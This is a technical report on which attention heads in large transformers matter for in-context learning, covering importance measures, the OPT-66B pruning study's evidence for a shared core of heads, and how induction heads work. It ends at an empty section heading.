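# Important attention heads in large transformers: where they sit across layers, and whether a shared core carries in-context learning

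## Attention heads, in-context learning and how importance is measured

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. At each word in a text, the head gathers information from earlier words and adds the result to the model's running representation of the text. Large models contain hundreds or thousands of heads. OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters, has 4,608, with 72 in each of its 64 layers.

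A large transformer can perform a task from just an instruction or a few solved examples in its prompt. Studies that disable or score a model's thousands of attention heads mostly find that a minority does much more of this work than the rest, but they differ on what that minority is. It could be a general core that serves many tasks; a set of induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word; a set of function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task; or a collection that changes from task to task. Some of this disagreement is about the models themselves, but much of it arises because researchers measure different things under the same name, so this report explains the measures before the findings.

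### Layers, heads and the residual stream

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →" as an illustration. The right continuation is "quack". For simplicity, we treat each word and each arrow as one token, the unit of text that the model processes. The model turns each token into a vector, which in OPT-66B is a list of 9,216 numbers. Every layer adds to this vector, which is called the token's residual stream.

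A layer works in two stages. Its attention heads run side by side, and each adds its output to the stream. Then a feed-forward network (FFN) processes the result at each token separately and adds its own output. Leaving aside some rescaling, if $z$ is the stream when it enters the layer, then

$$t = z + \sum_h \text{head}_h(z), \qquad z' = t + \text{FFN}(t).$$

Textbooks usually describe joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own smaller matrix and adding up the outputs. Removing a head therefore means dropping one term from this sum.

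At the last arrow of the prompt, a head compares a vector computed from that arrow (the query) with a vector computed from each token so far (the keys), and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average a third set of vectors (the values), then maps the result back into the residual stream. A head that puts most of its weight on "bark" and "roar" will add to the final arrow a blend of what it extracts from those two words, perhaps something like "an animal's noise belongs here". Another head may bring in information from "ducks". The FFN can't gather information from other tokens, since at the arrow it has access only to the arrow's own stream. It can turn "duck" plus "noise" into "quack" only after heads have brought both to the arrow, where the answer has to appear.

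The search for in-context learning starts with attention heads because without them no example in the prompt could affect the answer, but this doesn't mean that heads do most of the computation. In OPT-66B they hold 21.7 billion parameters and the FFNs hold 43.4 billion, so a map of the important heads covers about a third of the model's parameters.

### In-context learning and its two measures

In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Each solved example is called a shot. The ducks prompt is two-shot, and it would be zero-shot if it contained only an instruction ("name the sound a duck makes"). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, made these terms standard. On TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2%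 with several. Usage varies, and Bansal and colleagues count zero-shot prompts as in-context learning too.

The definition of in-context learning doesn't require a model to learn anything new. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. The ducks prompt looks like a case of recognition, because a large model's training data includes plenty of text about quacking, and the examples only indicate which fact about ducks the user wants.

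Researchers measure in-context learning ability in two different ways. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of prompts with worked examples that the model completes correctly. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measure it on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task, each with ten examples and one query. The other measure is how much the model's loss falls between an early and a later token in a text, which requires no tasks. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, subtract the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th and average the result over many texts. Yin and Steinhardt flip the sign,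 so that higher is better, and call it the token-loss difference.

In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, loss was about 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower at position 500 than at position 50, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high. This difference hardly changed with model size, whereas few-shot accuracy rises with size, and in the GPT-3 family it rose faster than zero-shot accuracy. The two measures are therefore unlikely to reflect the same ability, although Olsson and colleagues caution that a fixed reduction in loss is probably harder to achieve when the loss starts lower.

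A model can also show a larger token-loss difference while predicting late tokens less well. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared a looped model, which applies one block of its layers twice, with an ordinary model of the same effective depth. The looped model's loss fell more from early to late tokens, but only because it started much higher, and it was still higher at the end of the text. The looped model also did better on few-shot mathematics problems, so the token-loss difference and few-shot performance can agree on a ranking of models. Kapl and colleagues call the two measures "related but distinct", which seems right. The distinction matters for maps of heads because Yin and Steinhardt found that removing different heads does the most damage to each measure.

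### Scoring a head by ablation

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a head is to disable it and run the test again. The head's importance score is the accuracy of the whole model minus its accuracy without the head. If a model completes 80 of 100 animal prompts correctly, and 74 with one head disabled, that head scores six percentage points. A score near zero means the model can do without the head as long as all the others are in place. A negative score means the model does better without it.

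Negative scores are common enough to matter. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) disabled the 96 self-attention heads in one part of an English–French translation model, one at a time. Disabling a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality in only eight cases, and in four of those the translations improved.

Disabling a head means replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts. The choice matters when a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the input. Later layers come to depend on that constant, so zeroing it can severely damage the model's performance even though the head passes on no information about the prompt. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) takes this objection from the interpretability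 researcher Neel Nanda and uses mean ablation for that reason. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) says the two methods measure different notions of importance, since mean ablation removes only the variation around the constant and zero ablation removes the constant as well.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference in practice. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, against about 6% for five random heads. Yin and Steinhardt use means and report that their findings also hold with zeros. In the pilot tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, however, mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another, and the study went back to zeros.

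The result of mean ablation also depends on which texts are used to compute the average. If a head's output is averaged only over animal-noise prompts, the average may still encode "animal noises", and the ablated model would then keep the information the experiment was meant to remove. Yin and Steinhardt average over many tasks, which removes most of the information that identifies the task but keeps anything common to all the prompts.

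Both versions have two weaknesses. First, accuracy only registers a change in the model's top prediction. Removing a head may make "quack" considerably less likely, but if "quack" is still the most likely word, the head's score is zero. Second, later components tend to make up for a missing head, which is called self-repair, and this can hide a head that normally does important work.

The main obstacle to ablating heads one by one is the amount of computation. A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer needs $L \times H$ separate evaluations, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes. For OPT-66B, that is 4,608 runs through the test set. Testing 14 tasks, each with three different numbers of examples, brings the total to more than 190,000 runs. Bansal and colleagues judged this infeasible for heads and ablated only the 64 FFNs one by one.

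### The gradient score

For the heads they used a shortcut that Michel, Levy and Neubig had introduced. Let $A_h$ be the output of head $h$, and let the gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial A_h$ list how fast the loss on the correct answer would rise if each number in that output went up slightly. The score is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,A_h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|,$$

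the average over prompts of the absolute value of the product. One forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (computing the gradients) over the data give the scores of all heads at once, whether there are 48 or 4,608.

For example, suppose that on the ducks prompt a head's output is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.3). Their product is 2 × 0.1 + (−1) × 0.3 = −0.1, and the score is 0.1. Removing the head sets its output to (0, 0), a change of (−2, +1). The predicted change in loss is therefore −2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = +0.1, an increase, which means the head was helping.

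A second head has the same output but a gradient of (0.3, 0.5). Its product is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, so its score is again 0.1, but removing it should change the loss by −0.1. The score does not distinguish this head, which was pushing the model away from "quack", from the first.

The importance score uses the absolute value because a head can help on some prompts and hurt on others. If a head's product is −0.1 on half the prompts and +0.1 on the other half, the signed average is zero, and the head looks idle even though it affects the loss. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason, and recent pruning work such as *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) keeps it on the same grounds. However, a high score shows only that a head's output affects the loss, so the translation heads whose removal improved the output could well rank among the most important. A study can report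 the signed quantity as well. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) interprets heads with negative values as supportive and those with positive values as harmful, although it too uses the absolute value as its importance score.

Michel and colleagues rescale the importance scores within each layer so that every layer's scores have the same overall magnitude. This suits pruning, but a map of the rescaled scores can only show which heads stand out within their layer, not which layers matter most.

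Still, the score works well for its original purpose, choosing which heads to remove. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with the lowest-ranked, ranking them by gradient score preserved performance better than ranking them by the effect of ablating each one alone. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of those in BERT, an earlier language model, before performance noticeably declined.

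### Activation patching

Activation patching has a narrower purpose, which is to find the heads that carry the difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To apply it to the ducks prompt, we need a second prompt of the same form, such as "dogs → puppies, lions → cubs, ducks →", whose answer is "ducklings". We run the model on the first prompt and save every head's output. We then run it on the second prompt, replacing one head's output with the saved one, and check whether "quack" becomes more likely relative to "ducklings". We repeat this for each head.

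If patching a head's output from the noise prompt into the puppies prompt restores "quack", that output is sufficient for the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction, from the puppies prompt into the noise prompt, tests whether the original output was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can signal "noises" on its own, overwriting one in the noise prompt breaks nothing, because the other still works. Restoring one head in the puppies prompt also has no effect if the answer requires both. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a head is irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda treat zero and mean ablation as patching too, with zeros or averages in place of outputs from another prompt.

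Patching is more precise but tends to miss heads that do much the same thing in both prompts. A head that recognises the arrow format, or one that brings "ducks" to the final arrow, will score close to zero even though the model might be unable to do the task without it. An ablation study and a patching study can therefore produce different lists of important heads without either being wrong.

Patching takes no less compute than ablation, since each head needs its own run on each pair of prompts. Yin and Steinhardt's score for function-vector heads, which is a form of patching, covers 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. That requires about 3.8 million patched runs for a model with 1,024 heads, and would require 17 million for OPT-66B. Attribution patching reduces the number of runs by estimating each head's effect as the change in its output multiplied by the gradient. According to *Multimodal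 Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), it needs two forward passes and one backward pass in all. The gradient score is the absolute value of the same approximation when the head's output is replaced with zero.

| Method | Question it answers | Distinguishes help from harm | Cost for 4,608 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | How much accuracy does the model lose without this head? | Yes | 4,608 runs through the test set |
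| Gradient score | How strongly does this head's output bear on the loss, for better or worse? | No | One forward and one backward pass over the data |
| Activation patching | Does this head carry the difference between two prompts? | Yes | 4,608 runs per pair of prompts |

The approximation is rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing or replacing a head is a larger one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how later parts of the network respond. In their tests, head rankings from attribution patching and true patching had correlations between 0.35 and 0.72 (by Kendall's tau, on which 1 is perfect agreement), and one GPT-2 head that truly ranked 7th came out 27th. *AtP* (2024) describes how attribution patching can miss a component altogether when an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1. Small changes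 then barely move the weight, so the gradient is near zero even if a full replacement would shift it a long way. Gradient scores are usable for sorting thousands of heads into likely and unlikely candidates, but they are poor evidence about any single head.

### Comparing two rankings

Suppose each task now has its own ranking of the heads. To ask whether two tasks depend on the same heads is to ask how far their rankings agree, and the usual answer is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ heads whose positions in the two rankings differ by $d_i$,

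$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The coefficient $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If four heads rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one task and 2, 1, 3, 4 on another, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. The coefficient weights every head equally, including the thousands near the bottom whose order is mostly noise, so two tasks can share their crucial heads and still show a modest correlation. Statistical significance is little help in interpreting $\rho$, because with 4,608 heads, treated as independent, a correlation of only 0.04 is significant at the 1% level.

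Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ most important heads for one task that are also among the $k$ most important for another. It has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on $k$. The top 30% of 4,608 heads is about 1,382, and two unrelated lists of that length will share about 415 heads, or 30%, give or take a percentage point or two. An overlap of 30% at that cutoff therefore indicates no relation between the lists. In the top 2%, which is 92 heads, two unrelated lists would share fewer than two heads on average, so an overlap of 30% would be striking.

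Even that baseline can be too lenient, because it assumes that important heads could be anywhere in the model. If all the important heads for both tasks lay in the middle half of the layers, which contains 2,304 heads, two lists of 1,382 drawn at random from those heads would share about 829, or 60%. Overlap well above 30% may therefore show only that two tasks use the same region of the model, not the same heads.

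## The case for a shared core of heads: the OPT-66B study

The idea that a transformer relies on a minority of its heads dates from 2019, when two groups pruned translation models far smaller than OPT-66B. Michel and colleagues, who introduced the gradient score, also cut layers down to a single head. In most layers, the best head alone did about as well as all sixteen. The clear exception was the last layer of the attention that the decoder uses to read the source sentence. Keeping only one head there lowered BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, by more than 13 points from 36.

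Michel and colleagues then tested whether the same heads matter on different kinds of text. They removed heads one by one from the translation model and from BERT, and measured the damage on the usual test set and on a second set from another domain. The two measurements correlated at above 0.5 in both models, and the heads that mattered most in one domain tended to matter most in the other. The researchers called these heads "universally" important (their quotation marks), which is somewhat too strong because they changed only the text and kept the task the same.

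Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned much more heavily. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then continued training the model with a penalty for every open gate, so that the gates of less useful heads closed. In an English–Russian model with 48 heads in its encoder (the half that processes the source sentence), they removed 38 heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, they removed 44 of the 48 with a loss of 0.25 BLEU. The heads that lasted longest mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

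However, the encoder kept learning as heads were removed, and some functions moved to the remaining heads. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. The experiment therefore measured how few heads a model needs after adapting, which may be far fewer than the original model used.

### The experiment on OPT-66B

Both 2019 studies pruned models already trained on the task at hand. Bansal and colleagues instead studied OPT-66B, a model that picks up its task from the prompt. They chose it because it was then the largest openly available model of its type. They made a stronger claim than the earlier studies, that "a common task-agnostic subset of the attention heads" is responsible for in-context learning.

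The researchers tested OPT-66B on 14 English-language tasks. Three consist of science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), three test common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande), and eight come from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They ran each task with zero, one and five solved examples in the prompt, which gave 42 settings. For each setting, they ranked the 4,608 heads by gradient score. They scored the 64 FFNs by removing each in turn.

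In the study's code, Amazon's *llm interpret*, the gradient comes from the loss on the correct answer alone, but a head's score adds up its contributions at every token of the prompt. A head that acts at the tokens of the solved examples can therefore score as highly as one that acts at the answer. The code also omits the rescaling within layers that Michel and colleagues used, so scores can be compared across layers. The last layer is an exception because its scores are averaged over the answer's tokens only, which inflates them relative to the other layers.

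The important heads cluster in the intermediate layers, both on average and for individual tasks. Bansal and colleagues describe this pattern from heat maps and give no number for how concentrated the heads are.

The important FFNs come later, mostly from layer 31 on. With zero or one example in the prompt, removing any single FFN from the first 30 layers left accuracy on most tasks the same or slightly higher. With five examples, some early FFNs mattered too. Results for the later FFNs were erratic. Removing one could change accuracy on WSC (deciding what a pronoun refers to) or MultiRC (questions about a paragraph) by as much as 20 percentage points, in either direction. WSC has only 104 validation questions, so a 20-point change there is about 21 answers.

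### How much of the model they could remove

Bansal and colleagues next removed heads in groups, without retraining the model. For each task and number of examples, they set the outputs of the lowest-ranked 10% of heads to zero, tested the model, then removed the next 10%, and so on. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone, which is more than 3,200 heads holding roughly 15 billion of the model's 66 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sooner when they removed FFNs. It held until about 20% of them were gone with no examples in the prompt, and about 10% with one or five.

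They also removed heads and FFNs together. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the FFNs lowered average zero-shot accuracy by 5 points. With one example, accuracy fell by 6 points when 70% of the heads and 10% of the FFNs were removed, and with five examples, it fell by 4 points when 60% and 20% were removed. Accuracy drops sharply beyond roughly these levels of pruning. Lighter pruning did less damage, and with five examples, removing half the heads and 10% of the FFNs raised the average from 59% to 61%. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 tasks, in per cent.

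| Removed | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| 50% of heads | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 60% of heads | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| 70% of heads | 53 | 50 | 53 |
| 20% of FFNs | 56 | 48 | 56 |
| 30% of FFNs | 46 | 41 | 48 |
| 70% of heads and 20% of FFNs | 52 | 44 | 46 |

It looks safer to say that 60% of the heads can be removed with little loss than to say 70%. Removing 60% lowers the model's score by one or two points, and going from 60% to 70% lowers it by another three to six.

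The middle rows may also be the study's best evidence for a shared core. According to the caption of the grids, Bansal and colleagues removed heads by their aggregate score, averaged over all 14 tasks. If so, one fixed set of about 1,840 heads supports all 14 tasks at nearly full accuracy. However, the sample command for joint pruning in Amazon's code uses a task's own ranking. If the experiments did too, the rows show only that each task can do without 60% of the heads, which may be a different 60% for each task.

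The comparison between heads and FFNs is slightly unfair because the two differ so much in size. Removing 30% of the FFNs eliminates about 13 billion parameters, somewhat fewer than removing 70% of the heads, but does two or three times as much damage. A single FFN has nearly 700 million parameters, while a single head has fewer than 5 million. Head pruning can therefore remove small useless pieces, while FFN pruning must remove whole blocks, including their useful parts.

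### How far the full model beats guessing

Random guessing would average about 35% across the 14 tasks, so an average accuracy of 57% to 59% is only about 22 to 24 points above chance. Seven tasks offer two possible answers, so guessing gets half the questions right. Four tasks offer four answers and one offers three. Guessing rarely succeeds on the other two, because ReCoRD requires the model to pick a name from a passage and MultiRC counts a question only if the model judges every proposed answer correctly. The model's average accuracy also falls to roughly 35% when half its FFNs are removed.

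The full model is therefore 22 to 24 points better than guessing. Removing 70% of the heads eliminates 4 to 7 of those points, or about a fifth to a third of the margin. Removing 60% eliminates less than a tenth of it.

Bansal and colleagues plot accuracy for each task but don't compare it with chance, and on some tasks the model seems to have had little ability to lose. Zero-shot accuracy on WSC and on CB, which asks whether one statement follows from another, rose after 70% of the heads were removed. It seems more likely that the full model favoured one answer and pruning changed this bias than that the missing heads had been suppressing so much real skill. On a yes/no task, such a change can shift accuracy by many points without any change in understanding. Bansal and colleagues also note in an earlier version of the study that the full model's accuracy on MultiRC was low. Flat or rising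 curves on tasks like these are weak evidence about which heads matter, but they help keep the average steady.

The study also doesn't include a test that removes the same number of heads at random. Without one, the flat part of the curve may mean that the gradient scores correctly identified the useless heads, or that the model can lose almost any half of its heads with little effect. The second explanation is plausible because, in the zero-shot tests described below, the choice of ranking made hardly any difference until half the heads were gone. A random baseline would have required one extra curve per task. Removing the highest-scoring heads first would have been just as informative, because performance should collapse early if there is a core.

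### Agreement between tasks

Pruning heads for one task at a time can show that each task needs only a minority of them, but not that different tasks need the same ones. To test for sharing, Bansal and colleagues compared the heads' importance rankings across tasks. The rank correlation was positive and statistically significant for every pair of tasks in all three settings, though with so many heads even weak correlations can be significant. The average across the 91 pairs was about 0.34 with no examples and 0.36 with five. The highest correlation in any setting was 0.49, between WSC and WiC, the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

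ReCoRD differs most from the other tasks, with zero-shot correlations of 0.10 to 0.28. This may be partly because the code for ReCoRD scores a whole sentence with the missing name filled in, whereas for WSC or WiC it scores only "yes" or "no". Much of ReCoRD's score therefore reflects how well the model predicts ordinary words, which may rely on different heads from those that find the name.

The rankings also correlate across different numbers of examples. For the same task, the ranking with one example correlates at 0.41 on average with the ranking with five. The ranking with no examples correlates at 0.39 with the one-example ranking and at 0.37 with the five-example ranking. Bansal and colleagues expected the one-example and five-example rankings to agree best. They do, but the margin is small, about the size of the typical variation between tasks. Similar heads thus seem to matter whether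 or not the prompt contains examples, so it is unclear how much the scores reflect learning from examples.

A more practical test is to prune heads for one task using another task's ranking. Bansal and colleagues tried this on three of the tasks: ReCoRD, Winogrande (deciding which of two nouns fits a gap) and COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event). They pruned for each task using its own ranking, the aggregate ranking, and the two rankings from other tasks that correlated most and least with its own. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on all three tasks barely changed until half the heads were removed, whichever ranking they used. By the time 70% were removed, pruning with ReCoRD's ranking had sharply reduced accuracy on both COPA and Winogrande.

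The fall was smaller with one example and faded away with five. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that the important heads converge across tasks as examples are added, and the correlations are consistent with that. ReCoRD's correlation with COPA rises from 0.13 with no examples to 0.20 with five, and its correlation with Winogrande rises from 0.13 to 0.23.

The earlier version of the study also reports a surprising result that favours a shared core. With 70% of the heads removed, the model did better on ReCoRD when the heads were chosen by the aggregate ranking than by ReCoRD's own. A shared core could explain this, because averaging scores across tasks would cancel some of the noise in each task's scores and identify the core more reliably. If each task had its own set of heads, mixing in 13 other tasks should have made the ranking worse for ReCoRD. This is only one comparison on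 one task, so it is weak evidence.

The aggregate ranking was computed without two of the tasks, MathQA and LAMBADA. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, pruning by the aggregate ranking gave accuracies within one or two points of those from pruning by MathQA's own ranking. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, pruning by the task's own ranking worked clearly better. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the aggregate ranking generalises well to MathQA and less well to LAMBADA.

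The MathQA result is almost no evidence for a shared core. Its questions have five options, so guessing scores 20%, and all the plotted accuracies lie between 20% and 26%. When the full model is barely better than guessing, any two rankings will give similar curves. LAMBADA is the better test because guessing a word from the whole vocabulary scores close to zero and the plotted accuracies range up to almost 70%. On LAMBADA, the aggregate ranking misses heads needed for the task.

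### The puzzle of 0.13 and 71%

Bansal and colleagues noticed that ReCoRD's low correlation with COPA and Winogrande seemed to conflict with a common core, so they counted the overlap directly. Of the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD in the zero-shot setting, 71% are also in the top 30% for COPA and 76% are in the top 30% for Winogrande. If the rankings were unrelated, the overlap would be 30%. They conclude that the important heads are largely the same across these tasks but differ in order.

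That explanation does not account for a correlation as low as 0.13. If the two tasks share 71% of their top heads, the overlap alone produces a correlation, even if the order within the top group and within the rest is random. This is because heads in the top group for one task tend to be in the top group for the other.

To work it out, let each head's rank run from 0 for the least important to 1 for the most. The average rank is 0.5 overall, 0.85 in the top 30% and 0.35 in the remaining 70%. A head in the top group is therefore 0.35 above the average, and a head in the rest is 0.15 below it. With an overlap of 71%, the heads divide as follows:

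| Position of the heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|
| In the top group for both tasks | 0.30 × 0.71 = 21.3% |
| In the top group for ReCoRD only | 8.7% |
| In the top group for COPA only | 8.7% |
| In neither top group | 61.3% |

The covariance of the two rankings is the average product of these deviations:

$$0.213\,(0.35)^2 - 2\,(0.087)(0.35)(0.15) + 0.613\,(0.15)^2 \approx 0.031.$$

Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, and dividing by it gives a correlation of about 0.37. For any overlap $o$ between the two top groups, the same steps lead to

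$$\rho = 0.9\,(o - 0.3).$$

An overlap of 76% implies a correlation of 0.41, and a correlation of 0.13 implies an overlap of only 44%.

Both published figures could be right only if the rankings of heads within the groups were strongly negatively correlated between the two tasks, at about −0.7. The heads that matter least for COPA would have to rank near the top of the unimportant heads for ReCoRD, and vice versa. Nothing in the study suggests such a reversal, and Bansal and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

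Other numbers in the study suggest that the correlations are wrong. The aggregate ranking comes from averaging the scores of the 14 tasks. If 14 equally weighted rankings correlate with one another at 0.36, their average should correlate with each at about 0.63. If a few tasks with large scores dominate the average, it should correlate with those tasks even more strongly. Yet the aggregate ranking correlates with the individual task rankings at only 0.22 to 0.43, no better than they correlate with one another. The cross-shot correlations also look too low. A single task's rankings with one and with five examples correlate at 0.41 on average, less than the 0.47 between two different tasks, COPA and WSC, with five examples.

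Mistakenly correlating the sorted lists of head numbers, instead of each head's position in the list, would produce this pattern. Two lists would then agree only to the extent that heads from similar layers appear at similar points in them, and an average ranking would have no special resemblance to the rankings it came from. This explanation is a conjecture, but anyone who recomputes the scores with Amazon's code could check it by correlating the scores directly.

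If the reported correlations are too low, head importance is more similar across tasks than the study claims, which would help the case for a shared core. The main evidence would then be the overlap counts, which involve ReCoRD, the task that had looked least like the others. But there are only two such counts, both at the same cutoff and without examples in the prompt.

The 30% chance level is also too low a baseline, because important heads cluster in the intermediate layers. If they were all in the middle half of the model, they would overlap by 60% at random. The real heads are surely less strictly confined than that, so the right baseline is somewhere between 30% and 60%. Overlaps of 71% and 76% still exceed it, but nobody has measured the size of the difference.

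The pruning test uses the same cutoff as the 71% overlap figure, so it also tests whether the shared heads are enough for COPA. When Bansal and colleagues removed the 70% of heads that ranked lowest for ReCoRD, they kept the top 1,382. About 980 of these are also among COPA's top 1,382, but the pruning removed the other 400 or so of COPA's top heads, and accuracy on COPA fell sharply. So even if most of COPA's important heads also matter for ReCoRD, the shared ones were not enough to do the task. COPA seems to need a large common set plus several hundred heads that rank lower for ReCoRD.

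A top group of 1,382 heads is also large for what Bansal and colleagues call a "core nucleus". A claim about a small core would need data the study doesn't report, namely the overlap in the top 1% or 5% of heads, where chance agreement is low and a handful of general-purpose heads would stand out.

### Why so many heads seem unnecessary

Bansal and colleagues suggest that large language models may be undertrained for in-context learning, in which case OPT-66B has room for many more useful heads than its training produced. They connect this possibility with the argument by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) that large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. Bansal and colleagues propose adding training objectives that reward the basic operations of induction heads, and repeating the study on a version of OPT trained to follow instructions. They say they don't fully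 understand why most heads seem unimportant or why the important ones overlap.

The 2019 work gives some reason to doubt that spare heads are a sign of too little training, because they appeared as training went on. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning at each stage of training a small German–English translation model. In the first two passes through the data, removing any head hurt the score about equally, so there were no spare heads. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original score. A small translation model trained on the same data 40 times may be a poor guide to OPT-66B, but this is the only evidence here on how prunability changes during training.

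Heads that can be removed after training may also have been useful during it. Voita and colleagues trained new models from scratch with only the heads that had survived pruning in each layer. The new models did worse than the pruned ones. With 26 of 144 heads left, the pruned model scored 28.9 BLEU and the model trained from scratch scored 28.4. Voita and colleagues infer that heads are less likely to learn important roles when there are few of them from the start.

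A simpler possibility is that a task needs only a limited number of heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified attention model in which the number of hidden features in the data is known. With $H$ heads and $F$ features, pruning could remove about $H - F$ heads without much loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. This pattern was clear in two modified forms of attention that let a head output almost nothing when it has nothing relevant to attend to, but noisier in standard attention, which OPT uses. Still, the model shows how a fully trained network can have many spare heads simply because it has more than the problem requires. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) likewise interprets the 2019 pruning results as redundancy, but notes more recent evidence that a head's effect depends on context and on the other heads.

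A simpler explanation for OPT-66B is that some of the 70% of heads may be unnecessary for these tests but useful for other tasks. The 14 tasks are all in English, the prompts contain at most five examples, and most of the tests ask the model to choose among a few given answers. A model trained on a broad sample of text also needs to handle other languages, long documents and free-form writing. Bansal and colleagues list the English-only tasks and the small number of examples among their limitations. The aggregate ranking also did less well on LAMBADA, which is a hint that the model would need more heads for a wider set of tests.

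On the other hand, the model may be able to lose still more heads on these 14 tasks, because the pruning was greedy. Bansal and colleagues scored the heads once, in the intact model, and then removed them from the lowest score up. If two heads do the same job, the model can spare either one, so both may get low scores. Greedy pruning would then remove both, and the model could no longer do that job. Recomputing the scores after the first removal would show that the second head had become important. Bansal and colleagues cite work showing that greedy pruning is suboptimal for this sort of reason, and say they weren't trying to find the best way to prune. So 70% is a rough lower limit on the share of heads the model can spare on these tasks, and the heads that remained are only one set that works.

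## The case that the core consists of induction heads

The pruning experiments on OPT-66B suggest that a minority of its heads accounts for most of its in-context learning, but they don't show what those heads compute. The most specific proposal is that many of them are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

### How an induction head works

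Suppose a story mentions "the Dursleys" for the second time. The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and has just processed the second "urs". Predicting "leys" by induction takes two heads in different layers.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one just before it. At the first "leys", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "urs". In the later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "urs", and its keys from this information about preceding tokens. The query best matches the key at the first "leys", so the head attends there, copies the token's identity, and raises the logit of "leys", the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If nothing matches, the head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing.

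A single layer can't do this, because an attention weight depends only on the residual streams of the tokens being compared. The stream at "leys" contains nothing about the previous token until a head in an earlier layer copies that information there. The rule also doesn't depend on what the tokens are. When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a repeating sequence of random tokens, its induction heads still attended to the right places.

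Olsson and colleagues published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that tested how complete this account is. Scherlis replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating each head they recovered. The idealised pattern recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, exact matching of one token recovered about 65%, and also matching the last two tokens added another 10%. Together, these rules leave about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a tiny model.

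In large models, researchers usually identify induction heads by behaviour, using two scores. The prefix-matching score measures whether a head attends to the right place. In the version that Bansal and colleagues used, a sequence of $L$ different random tokens appears four times in a row, and the score is

$$P_h = \frac{1}{3L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{4L}\;\sum_{j<i,\;x_j=x_i} a_{i,\,j+1},$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $a_{i,\,j+1}$ is the head's attention from position $i$ to position $j+1$. The inner sum adds up the attention on tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. A head that always puts 80% of its attention there scores 0.8.

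The copying score measures how strongly a head promotes the token it attends to over other tokens in the sequence. Once the average effect is subtracted, the score is the attended token's share of the head's total boost to the logits of tokens in the sequence. If a head raises the attended token's logit by 3 units above average and two other tokens' logits by 1 unit each, the score is 0.6. Many heads copy without doing induction, because they copy from somewhere other than where the pattern last occurred.

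### Evidence from training and from small models

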